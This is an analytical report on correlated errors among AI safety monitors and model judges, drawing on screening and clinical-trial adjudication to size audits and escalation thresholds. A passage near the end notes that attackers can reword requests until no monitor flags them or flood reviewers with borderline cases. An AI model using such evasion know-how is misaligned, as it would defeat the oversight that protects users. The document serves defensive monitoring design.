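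Kohli gave 1,000 items to nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each item had two sentences, and the judges had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' average error correlation was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above 2.56.

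The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%). If each judge had kept the same error pattern but voted independently of the others, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The judges were right in 90.9% of their 319 unanimous verdicts. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong, but these judges were unanimously wrong on 29 items. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items. An alarm on any disagreement would have sounded for about 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes and missed the 29 unanimous ones. It would also have sent 68% of all items to review.

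These were tests of language inference, not safety, and many items had no clear answer. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench's comparisons of AI answers. Changing the instructions' wording or the randomness setting made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

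Agreement among repeated runs of one model is even weaker confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1, an older model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the answers were the same in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Effective votes describe how much a panel's average varies, but they don't measure how often every rater fails at once. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of the 2,000 harmful cases, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. The number of cases that all three miss could still be anywhere from 0 to 20. If their errors were fully independent, the expected number would be two.

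In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that models failed together more often than pairwise correlations predicted. All 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with a predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Even so, a team with three or more monitors should count joint misses directly rather than infer them from pairwise correlations.

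### Pairing models from different families

Using monitors from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements in five datasets were true, and a false agreement meant that both models in a pair accepted the same false statement. The researchers read these judgements from the models' answers and from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

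| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across model families, but false agreement fell by only about one percentage point with one type of probe and rose slightly with the other, because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest is overlap that would occur even if errors were independent, and it depends on how accurate the models are. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between the family averages.

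Accuracy made more difference. After adjusting so that both accepted the same number of statements, false agreement was 13.3% for the models' own answers and 9.1% for probes of the first type. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer errors.

In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs of models from the same family than for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using different models may still help more than using different prompts. For *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product descriptions, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues found that three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family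 with three prompts. But the 21 judges made from seven families with three prompts each were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

A team choosing a second monitor should therefore measure how many of the first monitor's misses each candidate catches, rather than judge the candidates by who developed them.

### Finding shared errors from contradictions

Without labels, we can't tell from agreement how many errors the judges share. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and every judge had rated it correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions, such as the usual one in latent-class models that judges' errors are independent.

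However, contradictions can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one. We can detect this error without knowing which statement is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the contradiction floor (the paper calls it the consistency floor), because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

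Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten pairs, both also accept the true statement. The floor is then 6%, but the actual rate of false agreement is 10%.

The floor can miss a case if either model accepts the false statement but rejects the true one. When both do so, their wrong answers are perfectly consistent and look the same as if both models were right. Gorbett and colleagues show that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can reveal how often this happens without an assumption about which statements are true.

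How much the floor catches depends a lot on how the models answer. It caught 71–98% of the false agreements in the models' own answers, partly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. Adjusting for this tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. With probes, the floor caught 5–77%. Raters that have learned to avoid contradicting themselves have a low floor no matter how many mistakes they share, so a low floor is not evidence of safety.

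A safety team could ask each monitor, in separate queries, whether a response is harmful and whether it is harmless. If both monitors answer "yes" to both questions, they share an error. But if neither detects a coded threat, both will answer that it is harmless and not harmful, as they would for a cake recipe. The method also requires every response to be either harmful or harmless, and not both, which may not hold when the rule doesn't settle a case.

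### How many agreed cases to audit

A team therefore has to check some of the cases on which its monitors agree. If it wants to know how common shared misses are, it should choose these cases at random from those that no monitor flagged. When n audits find no harmful cases, the 95% upper limit on the share that are harmful is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

In the two-monitor example, neither monitor flags about 178,700 cases. The table shows how many audits are needed to establish different limits, if none of the audited cases is harmful:

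| Upper limit on the harmful share | Shared misses this allows | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,787 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 179 | 2,995 |
| 0.041% | 74 | about 7,200 |
| 0.01% | 18 | 29,956 |

An audit of 299 cases could find nothing harmful even if the monitors jointly missed most of the 2,000 harmful cases. To rule out the 74 shared misses that a correlation of 0.3 would produce, the team would need to audit about 7,200 cases and find none harmful. At 50 a week, that would take nearly three years, and the monitors would probably have changed by then.

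Even 7,200 audits may not be enough. If the monitors' errors were independent, 20 harmful cases would remain among those that neither monitor flagged, and the audit would have a 55% chance of finding at least one. The team would then be unable to rule out there being 74 such cases. For a better than 80% chance of ruling that out, it would need about 18,700 audits, of which up to three could find a harmful case. That is almost as many reviews as it would take to check all 19,170 disagreements.

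Scarinci and colleagues audited agreed cases, though for product data rather than safety. They accepted a label without review when the majority of their 21 judges matched the label assigned by the dataset's generator. One expert then checked a random sample of 400 accepted labels and overturned 12, or 3.0%. None of the 12 was among the 100 sampled cases on which all 21 judges had agreed. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

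Measuring shared misses takes much less work with a test set of known harmful cases. With 1,000 such cases, the two monitors should both miss about ten if their errors are independent and about 37 if the correlation is 0.3, a difference that is easy to detect. But a test set contains only kinds of harm that someone has already recognised, whereas random audits can also find unexpected kinds.

Auditors can find more errors per case by starting with agreed cases on which one of the raters was unsure. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the statements that both probes accepted, starting with those on which one probe was unsure. Of the top tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all these statements. This ranking helps auditors find examples of shared errors, but it can't replace the random sample, because errors that both raters make confidently would come last.

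The auditor can also miss harmful cases. An auditor who recognises 90% of them would need about 8,000 audits instead of 7,200 to establish the same limit. This adjustment assumes the auditor is as good at recognising harm that both monitors missed as any other harm. If the monitors missed a coded threat because it looks innocent, the auditor may well miss it for the same reason, and even a very large audit would then find nothing.

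## What has disagreement-triggered review achieved in medicine?

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on disagreement alarms, because a tumour that every reader missed is usually found within a few years. A second reader finds extra cancers, and screening programmes can avoid recalling more healthy women for tests by reviewing the cases on which the two readers disagree. But reviewers also clear some women who turn out to have cancer, and a tumour that both readers miss does not trigger a review.

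### Double reading in breast screening

In many European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step known as arbitration or consensus. Radiology Monthly's *Double Reading Improves Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) summarises a study of 805,206 women at 33 English centres, which allows a comparison of three rules:

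| Rule | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| The first reader decides alone | 4.76% |
| Either reader can recall | 6.19% |
| Arbitration settles disagreements | 4.08% |

The second reader alone had spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found. Compared with a single reader, double reading with arbitration therefore recalled about 5,500 fewer women and found up to 627 more cancers. The gain in cancers found may be smaller, because arbitration could have dismissed some that the first reader had flagged.

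Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also increases recalls. In the 99,013 Dutch screenings analysed in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), the second radiologist's extra recalls led to the detection of 82 more cancers but raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway until their next screening, two years later. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). A score of 2, "probably benign", from either of them was enough to send the case to a consensus discussion. The table counts any score of 2 or more as a flag:

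| | Women | Cancers found at this screening | Women dismissed without recall | Cancers found later among those dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists flagged | 14,204 | 2,327 (16.4%) | 3,234 | 54 (1.7%) |
| Exactly one flagged | 35,818 | 697 (1.9%) | 27,008 | 340 (1.3%) |
| Neither flagged | 437,096 | 0 | 437,096 | 2,385 (0.5%) |

The radiologists disagreed about 7.4% of the women, and 1.9% of those disagreements led to a cancer diagnosis, which happens to match the share of disagreements that are harmful in the two-monitor example. The cases they disagreed about contained 23% of all the cancers found at screening, so reviewing them was worthwhile despite the low yield.

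British screening units have reported similar or somewhat higher yields. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 128 cancers among 5,635 arbitrations in Coventry, or 2.3%. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports 40 among 815 at a unit in Northern Ireland, or 4.9%.

The share of all detected cancers that came from disagreements varied much more. It was 3.6% in Coventry, 23% in Norway and 8.5% at the London unit studied in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013). One possible reason is that a Norwegian radiologist could send a case to discussion over a finding that was probably benign, which may have helped detect cancers that both readers would otherwise have cleared.

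### Cancers that the reviewers dismissed

The Norwegian reviewers dismissed three-quarters of the disputed cases. Of the women they dismissed, 340 were later diagnosed with cancer, 97 between screenings and 243 at the next one. Not all of these dismissals were mistakes, because some tumours may have grown later or in a different place. If the dismissed women had developed cancer at the same rate as women whom neither radiologist flagged, about 147 would have been diagnosed. Some of the excess of about 190 could reflect a higher underlying risk among the dismissed women.

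Even if all 340 cancers had been visible at the first screening, the reviewers would have caught two-thirds of the cancers in the disputed cases (697 of 1,037). Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year instead of two. This would give reviewers an option between immediate recall and full dismissal, but it would add work and false alarms.

The alarm did not help with most of the cancers that appeared between screenings, because neither radiologist had flagged 735 of these 911 women. Many of the tumours were probably not visible at the time, but earlier reviews by radiologists who knew the diagnosis found that 20–25% of such cancers could be seen on the previous mammogram. At that rate, about 150 to 180 of the tumours were visible but missed by both Norwegian radiologists. If their misses had been independent, we would expect both to have missed between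 50 and 115, depending on how many of the 340 dismissed cancers were already there. Hindsight makes a tumour easier to see, so this is only weak evidence that radiologists tend to miss the same ones.

### When one of the readers is an AI system

Replacing one reader with an AI system saves human reading time but creates more disagreements to settle. Warren, Venton and colleagues tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), using the records of 45,602 women from two London centres. They replaced the second reader's original decision with a Google AI system's, then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the resulting cases.

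| | Arbitrations with two human readers | Arbitrations with one human and the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, which arbitrates disagreements | 891 (3.9%) | 2,158 (9.4%) | +142% |
| Centre 2, which arbitrates every recall | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) | +22% |

Centre 2's percentage increase is smaller partly because the centre already arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted a recall. Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. On that assumption, their counts imply that total reading time would fall by about 34%, but the paper reports 40%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a related evaluation, used the same assumption and found 60% more arbitrations and 32% less reading time.

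After arbitration, a human paired with the AI did about as well as two humans. But the AI had flagged many cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, and arbitration removed most of that advantage. Of the 371 women in the study whose cancer appeared between screenings or at the next screening, the human and the AI together had flagged 124, but only 31 were still marked for recall after arbitration. Two human readers had flagged 51, of whom 21 were still marked for recall.

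Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recall. The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of these, and in 36 the AI had marked the wrong place. In most of the others it had marked the right place, sometimes along with false alarms elsewhere. The readers also knew that the AI couldn't compare a mammogram with earlier ones. Their scepticism was often justified, since they correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 of the 3,124 cancer-free women it had flagged for recall. A more sensitive rater may therefore add little if reviewers can't tell its correct warnings from its false ones.

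An AI can also act as an extra reader after the humans have finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which an AI sent 1,345 additional cases for human review. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 122 reviews, but about 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. At a minute each, reviewers would spend about two hours for each cancer found, not counting the tests on the 44 recalled women without cancer. In a simulation, a stricter setting cut the reviews to 896 and still found ten of the 11 cancers.

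### Central reading in drug trials

Trials of cancer drugs often depend on whether scans show tumours growing or shrinking. To prevent bias, sponsors send the scans to radiologists who don't know which treatment the patient received. The US Food and Drug Administration recommended in 2004 that two radiologists read each patient's scans, according to *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?*. If they disagree on a result that matters to the trial, a third radiologist, called the adjudicator, usually chooses between their assessments.

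Readers disagree much more often in blinded independent central review (BICR) of cancer trials than in breast screening. Applied Clinical Trials' *Discordance Between BICR Readers* (2010) covers 40 trials with 12,299 patients. The two readers disagreed about the patient's best response to treatment in 23% of cases and about the date the cancer progressed in 31%. Schmid, Raunig and colleagues (2021), in *Radiologists and Clinical Trials*, reviewed seven decades of research and consider 25–40% a reasonable benchmark for disagreement between experts interpreting the same image.

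The rates are high partly because readers apply fixed thresholds to measurements that vary slightly. Under the usual criteria, a cancer has progressed if the tracked tumours have grown by at least 20%. Schmid and colleagues describe a case in which one reader measured growth of 19.7% and the other 20.1%, so an adjudicator had to decide.

Readers may also agree that a cancer has progressed but disagree about when. *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?* (Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers in five lung cancer trials disagreed about the date of progression for 39.3% of patients. In about half of these disagreements, one reader reported progression later than the other, usually by one treatment cycle.

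Which cases go to adjudication also depends on what counts as a disagreement. Under a strict rule, a case goes to adjudication if one reader dates progression from a CT scan and the other from a bone scan taken a day later. Applied Clinical Trials recommends assigning one date to all scans from a visit and adjudicating only differences that affect the trial's main result.

### Separate baselines for diseases and questions

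Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the standard*, calculated how much disagreement to expect for each type of cancer. They compared trial-site doctors' assessments with the final central review in 39 trials of the drug pembrolizumab, run by its maker, Merck. The two disagreed for 17.7% of patients on whether the cancer had progressed, and for 12.2% on whether the tumours had responded to treatment.

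Of the 12 cancers studied, liver cancer had the highest rate of disagreement about progression (22.8%) but the lowest about response (5.4%). A 22% rate of disagreement about progression would therefore be normal in a liver cancer trial but almost double the expected rate in melanoma (11.8%).

Goldmacher and colleagues attribute the low disagreement about response in liver cancer partly to how rarely the tumours responded. Central reviewers recorded a response in 15.1% of liver cancer patients and 61.5% of cervical cancer patients. Disagreement in cervical cancer was 20.0%. But rarity can't explain the whole difference. If site doctors recorded responses as often as central reviewers did, chance alone would produce disagreement on 26% of liver cancer patients and 47% of cervical cancer patients. Observed disagreement was about a fifth of the chance level for liver cancer and two-fifths for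 cervical cancer.

When site doctors and central reviewers disagreed about progression, the site doctors were the ones who reported it in 66% of cases. They had other medical information about the patient, such as blood tests, that the central reviewers mostly couldn't see. An AI monitor with access to a user's whole history may likewise disagree with one that is given only the latest message, even if both are working well.

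### How sponsors monitor readers

Sponsors look for patterns across many cases instead of treating each disagreement as a reader's mistake. In the trials that Goldmacher and colleagues studied, sponsors tracked how often cases went to adjudication and how often the adjudicator sided with each reader. They also had readers reassess some of their own cases after a delay to check their consistency. If adjudications rose significantly, an investigation into the cause could lead to retraining.

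*Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* (Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues, 2021) proposes warning limits for both trials and individual readers. Across six trials, readers disagreed about the date of progression for 32.9% of patients. A trial would trigger an alarm if its disagreement rate exceeded 50% once readers had assessed more than 50 patients. A reader with more than 25 adjudications would trigger one if adjudicators sided with that reader less than 25% of the time. For the ten readers with enough cases, that share ranged from 27.7% to 77.8%, so none of them would have triggered an alarm.

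How often an adjudicator sides with a reader depends heavily on the other reader, though. Suppose a reader is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, errors are independent, and the adjudicator is always right. The adjudicator would side with this reader in 32% of disagreements with a colleague who is wrong 5% of the time, but in 69% of disagreements with one who is wrong 20% of the time. A team should compare readers on this rate only after allowing for who they were paired with.

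Most disagreements in these trials were not clear mistakes. The 2021 lung cancer study classified 74.2% of them as medically justifiable differences, based on adjudicators' comments. Applied Clinical Trials reports a similar figure, 77%, for a set of breast cancer trials and attributes the other 23% to reader error. Both figures may be too high, because the reviewers in the breast cancer trials worked at the same facility as the original readers, and the adjudicators' comments in the lung cancer trials varied in quality.

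Schmid and colleagues recommend investigating when readers disagree much less often than expected, as well as much more often. They also warn against reducing disagreement by making the readers less independent. If one radiologist chooses which tumours both will measure, they will agree more often, but a poor choice will affect both results.

### The Swedish trial of risk-based reading

Estimated risk, as well as disagreement, can be used to decide which cases deserve more attention. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a Swedish trial in which an AI's assessment of risk determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*,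 the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this system or to standard double reading.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity (the share of cancer-free women who were not recalled) was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. This difference could easily be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that reading workload fell by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

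The saving is possible because AI can assign a risk score before anyone reads the case, whereas a disagreement alarm needs two readings of every case. For AI monitors, a second automated reading takes few resources, so the saving would matter mainly when people do the reading. The trial doesn't show that risk is a better trigger than disagreement, because it tested the risk scores and the detection support together, and the comparison group had no AI.

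If the AI can't recognise a kind of tumour, it may give the mammogram a low risk score, and then only one radiologist will look at it. The trial checked for this by counting the cancers that appeared later, which were no more common than with standard double reading.

### Which lessons apply to AI oversight

AI safety teams can set separate baselines, repeat some cases and investigate unusually low disagreement. They can also follow up a sample of the cases that reviewers dismiss. They could check these again after a few months or watch the accounts involved more closely for a while. Martiniussen and colleagues similarly suggest an earlier screening for women whose cases were dismissed.

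Follow-up is less informative for AI, however, because developers never learn of many harms. A tumour that reviewers dismissed will usually grow until someone diagnoses it, and a cancer registry will record it. If a monitor passes a conversation that helped someone plan a fraud, the developer may never find out, and would then have no equivalent of the 340 later diagnoses in Norway. Developers can partly make up for this by slipping known harmful cases into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers dismiss, but this tests only for known kinds of harm.

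Screening also doesn't face adversaries, whereas a person trying to misuse an AI system can reword a request until no monitor flags it. An attacker could also try to overwhelm the reviewers with borderline requests. In the earlier example, two monitors disagree on 48% of borderline cases, so 10,000 such requests would add about 4,800 disagreements to the usual 19,170. A disagreement rate measured on ordinary traffic would not predict either attack.

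Finally, medical programmes can rely more on agreement between readers than AI teams can. Schmid and colleagues argue that two readers will rarely make the same error, but they also describe a prostate cancer trial in which several readers applied an out-of-date version of the criteria and had to assess the scans again. Models trained on much of the same data may make many more of the same errors than those readers did, and Kohli's nine model judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

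## When should a disagreement be sent to a human reviewer?

A disagreement is worth a human reviewer's time when the expected loss that review would prevent is greater than the cost of the review. Let p be the probability that the case is harmful given the votes, L the loss that review would prevent if it is harmful, and c the cost of a review. The basic rule is:

review if p × L > c

In the two-monitor example, 360 of the 19,170 cases that exactly one monitor flags are harmful. Reviewing such a case is therefore justified only if catching a harmful one prevents a loss at least about 53 times the cost of a review. The threshold is 1.3 times when both monitors flag the case and nearly 9,000 times when neither does.

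The rule applies the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this principle for classifiers.

The figure of 53 depends on the monitors. In the earlier pairing of a broad monitor with a selective one, a loss of 2.6 review costs is enough to justify reviewing a lone flag from the selective monitor, compared with 15 for one from the broad monitor. The effect of shared errors depends on which errors are correlated. If the two original monitors' misses and false alarms both have a correlation of 0.3, the monitors disagree less often, but the share of disagreements that are harmful is unchanged, so the figure stays at 53. If only their misses are correlated, it rises to 76.

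### Putting a figure on the loss

Review sometimes prevents only a small part of the harm an answer causes. If an AI system has already given someone dangerous instructions, a reviewer may only be able to stop the system from doing so again. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters and what the review costs. In a test where reviewers could read 20% of answers, ranking by all four factors did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, but that result depends on the test's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

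The decision also depends on whose losses are counted. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied when a content-moderation model should hand a case to a person. They priced a review by the reviewer's hourly pay and a mistake by the business lost when customers leave, which leaves out harm to anyone but the company. At those prices, a mistake costs only about 1.6 times as much as a review. In the two-monitor example, a safety team using that ratio would review the cases both monitors flagged and none of the cases only one flagged.

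Their cost formula mistakenly counts the same loss twice, because it adds a cost for each missed error and subtracts one for each error caught. As a result, it favours escalation once the chance of a mistake exceeds 32%, rather than the 64% that the basic rule would require.

### Comparing review policies

The table compares five policies on the same 200,000 cases, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes:

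| Cases reviewed | Reviews | Harmful cases found | Reviews per harmful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 2,115 | 1,620 | 1.3 |
| Monitor A flags | 11,700 | 1,800 | 6.5 |
| Either monitor flags | 21,285 | 1,980 | 10.8 |
| The monitors disagree | 19,170 | 360 | 53 |
| All cases | 200,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

Reviewing every flagged case finds 1,980 of the 2,000 harmful cases, at an average of 10.8 reviews per harmful case found. The double flags account for 1,620 of those harmful cases and only a tenth of the reviews. Adding the lone flags takes 19,170 more reviews to find the other 360, or about 53 reviews each.

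Suppose missing one harmful case is as bad as doing 20 reviews. Reviewing only double flags is then better than reviewing every flag. Counting both the reviews and the missed harm, its total burden is equivalent to 9,715 reviews, compared with 21,685 for reviewing every flag. The average of 10.8 reviews per harmful case caught is misleading here because it makes reviewing every flag seem worthwhile. If missing a harmful case is as bad as doing 100 reviews, reviewing every flag is better, with a total of 23,285 compared with 40,115.

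A plain disagreement alarm sends only the 19,170 disagreements to a human reviewer. This makes sense only if the system acts on double flags automatically, for instance by blocking the response. Otherwise 1,620 harmful cases get through without review. If the system blocks every double-flagged case, it also blocks 495 benign ones.

Doctors face a similar choice between doing nothing, ordering a test and treating at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for it. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only in between. For monitors, let W be the cost of wrongly acting on a benign case. With a perfect reviewer, acting at once is cheaper than reviewing if:

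(1 − p) × W < c

About 23% of double flags are benign, so automatic blocking is cheaper if wrongly blocking a response costs less than 4.3 reviews.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose a reviewer recognises a share s of harmful cases and wrongly acts on a share f of benign ones. Compared with leaving the case alone, review is worthwhile if:

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly acts on 2% of benign ones, and each wrongful action costs as much as ten reviews. A lone flag is then worth reviewing only if missing a harmful case would cost at least about 71 times as much as a review, compared with 53 times if the reviewer made no errors. The reviewer's catch rate should be measured on disputed cases, which are likely to be harder than average. Norwegian breast-screening reviewers, for example, may have missed up to a third of the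 cancers in disputed cases.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that review raises accuracy on a set of cases only if the reviewer is more accurate than the automatic decision on that set. This is hard to achieve when harm is rare. Taking no action on lone flags is right 98.1% of the time, so a reviewer who is right 95% of the time would make about 960 mistakes on those cases instead of 360. But the reviewer would catch 342 harmful cases, so review could still be worthwhile if missing harm is far worse than wrongly blocking something harmless.

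Yu and colleagues tested review rules on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a dangerous day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as having to do three. Under those assumptions, a reviewer who never makes mistakes should check a prediction of "safe" if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "dangerous" only if that chance is above 33%.

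One of the tested rules sent 74.8% of days to review and caught 93.2% of the model's errors. Its total loss was equivalent to 1.244 reviews a day, more than the loss from having a perfect reviewer check every day. A simple rule based on the model's confidence sent 31.0% of days to review and had a loss of 0.416. An estimator trained to predict the model's errors ranked them slightly better than confidence did, but its loss was 0.567 because it had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples. A safety team has the same difficulty with lone flags, since a small error in p can move a case across the threshold.

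### Fitting reviews to capacity

Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers can't read every case that passes the test, it is best to rank cases by expected saving, p × L − c, and work down the list. Suppose reviewers can read 2,500 of the 200,000 cases and all harms are equally serious. Reading the double flags first, then as many lone flags as they have room for, would find about 1,627 harmful cases. Reading 2,500 randomly chosen flagged cases would find about 233, and reading 2,500 disagreements would find 47.

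The order of review can change when the possible harms differ. If one review costs 1 unit, a lone flag on a case where review could prevent a loss of 5,000 units has an expected loss of 94 units. A double flag on a case with a possible loss of 100 units has an expected loss of 77 units, so the lone flag should be reviewed first.

Human review also causes delay. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models review as a queue, which grows without limit unless reviewers can finish cases faster than new ones arrive. A reviewer who spends an average of five minutes on each case and reads for 30 hours a week can handle 360 cases a week. A team that received the example's 200,000 cases every week would need 60 reviewers for all flagged cases but only six for double flags. Those six would have almost no spare time,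 and under the paper's queueing model a double-flagged case would wait an average of 38 minutes before anyone opened it. A seventh reviewer would cut the average wait to under three minutes.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that each case sent for review can delay the ones behind it, so the burden of sending one changes with the length of the queue. It makes sense to raise the threshold when reviewers are busy and lower it when they are free. But a team that keeps the threshold high for months is in effect deciding how much harm to accept. If it can read only its double flags, it is acting as though missing a harmful case is always less bad than having to do 53 reviews.

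### The "Trust or Escalate" guarantee

A team may not be able to put a price on harm. It can instead choose how often it wants automatic verdicts to be right and use labelled cases to set a confidence threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Their model judges compared pairs of AI answers or summaries, and the target was agreement with the majority of human annotators. The method has six steps:

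1. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
2. Collect human labels for a random sample of cases. The main experiments used 500.
3. Set a very high confidence threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that pass it.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck in the sample.
5. Lower the threshold gradually, and keep the last value before the upper limit exceeds 10%.
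6. Accept the judge's verdict on new cases above the threshold. Pass the others to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and give no automatic verdict if no judge is confident enough.

The upper limit makes the test stricter than it looks. If 200 of the labelled cases pass a threshold, the team can accept a 10% limit only if the judge disagrees with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%.

Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries. With a target of 90%, the method met the target in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it judged every case. When they used the observed rate of disagreement instead of the upper limit, GPT-4 Turbo met the target in only 47.5% of runs, although it gave verdicts on almost the same share of cases. These models are old, but the method works with any judge that gives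 a usable confidence score.

A stricter agreement target sends more cases to human reviewers. In the data from *Trust or Escalate*, the judges gave a verdict on 96.0% of summaries when the target was 70% agreement, but on only 28.9% when it was 95%. *SCOPE*, a later method for judging pairs of answers, also lets the user choose an acceptable error rate.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases come from the same source as future ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. An attacker who searches for requests that the judge confidently passes would be a much harsher test. The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so a mistake that the judge shares with most annotators counts as a success.

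An overall guarantee is almost useless when harm is rare. In the two-monitor example, a monitor that never flagged anything would meet a 95% target without sending any cases to a person. A safety team therefore needs a separate limit on the share of passed cases that are harmful. To establish a limit of 0.1% with the same 10% chance of error, the team would need about 2,300 labelled passed cases, none of them harmful.

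### Accept when confident

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with newer models. The first judge is Jev, the classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. If its most likely label has a high enough probability, that label stands. If not, GPT-6 Astra decides without seeing Jev's answer. Jev costs about 277 times less per judgment than GPT-6.

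With a threshold of 0.9, fixed before the test, Jev sent 31.5% of 1,610 comparisons of AI answers to GPT-6. Those comparisons contained 85% of Jev's errors. Jev and GPT-6 together were right 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-6 alone (92.5%), and cost 41% as much.

How a team chooses the threshold strongly affects how often the combination loses more accuracy than intended. Li and colleagues wanted it to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. In simulations, choosing the lowest threshold whose measured loss on a small labelled sample was within two points broke that limit on other cases 40–50% of the time. Requiring even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced the failures to about 5% with about 100 labels, and setting a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks reduced them to under 1%.

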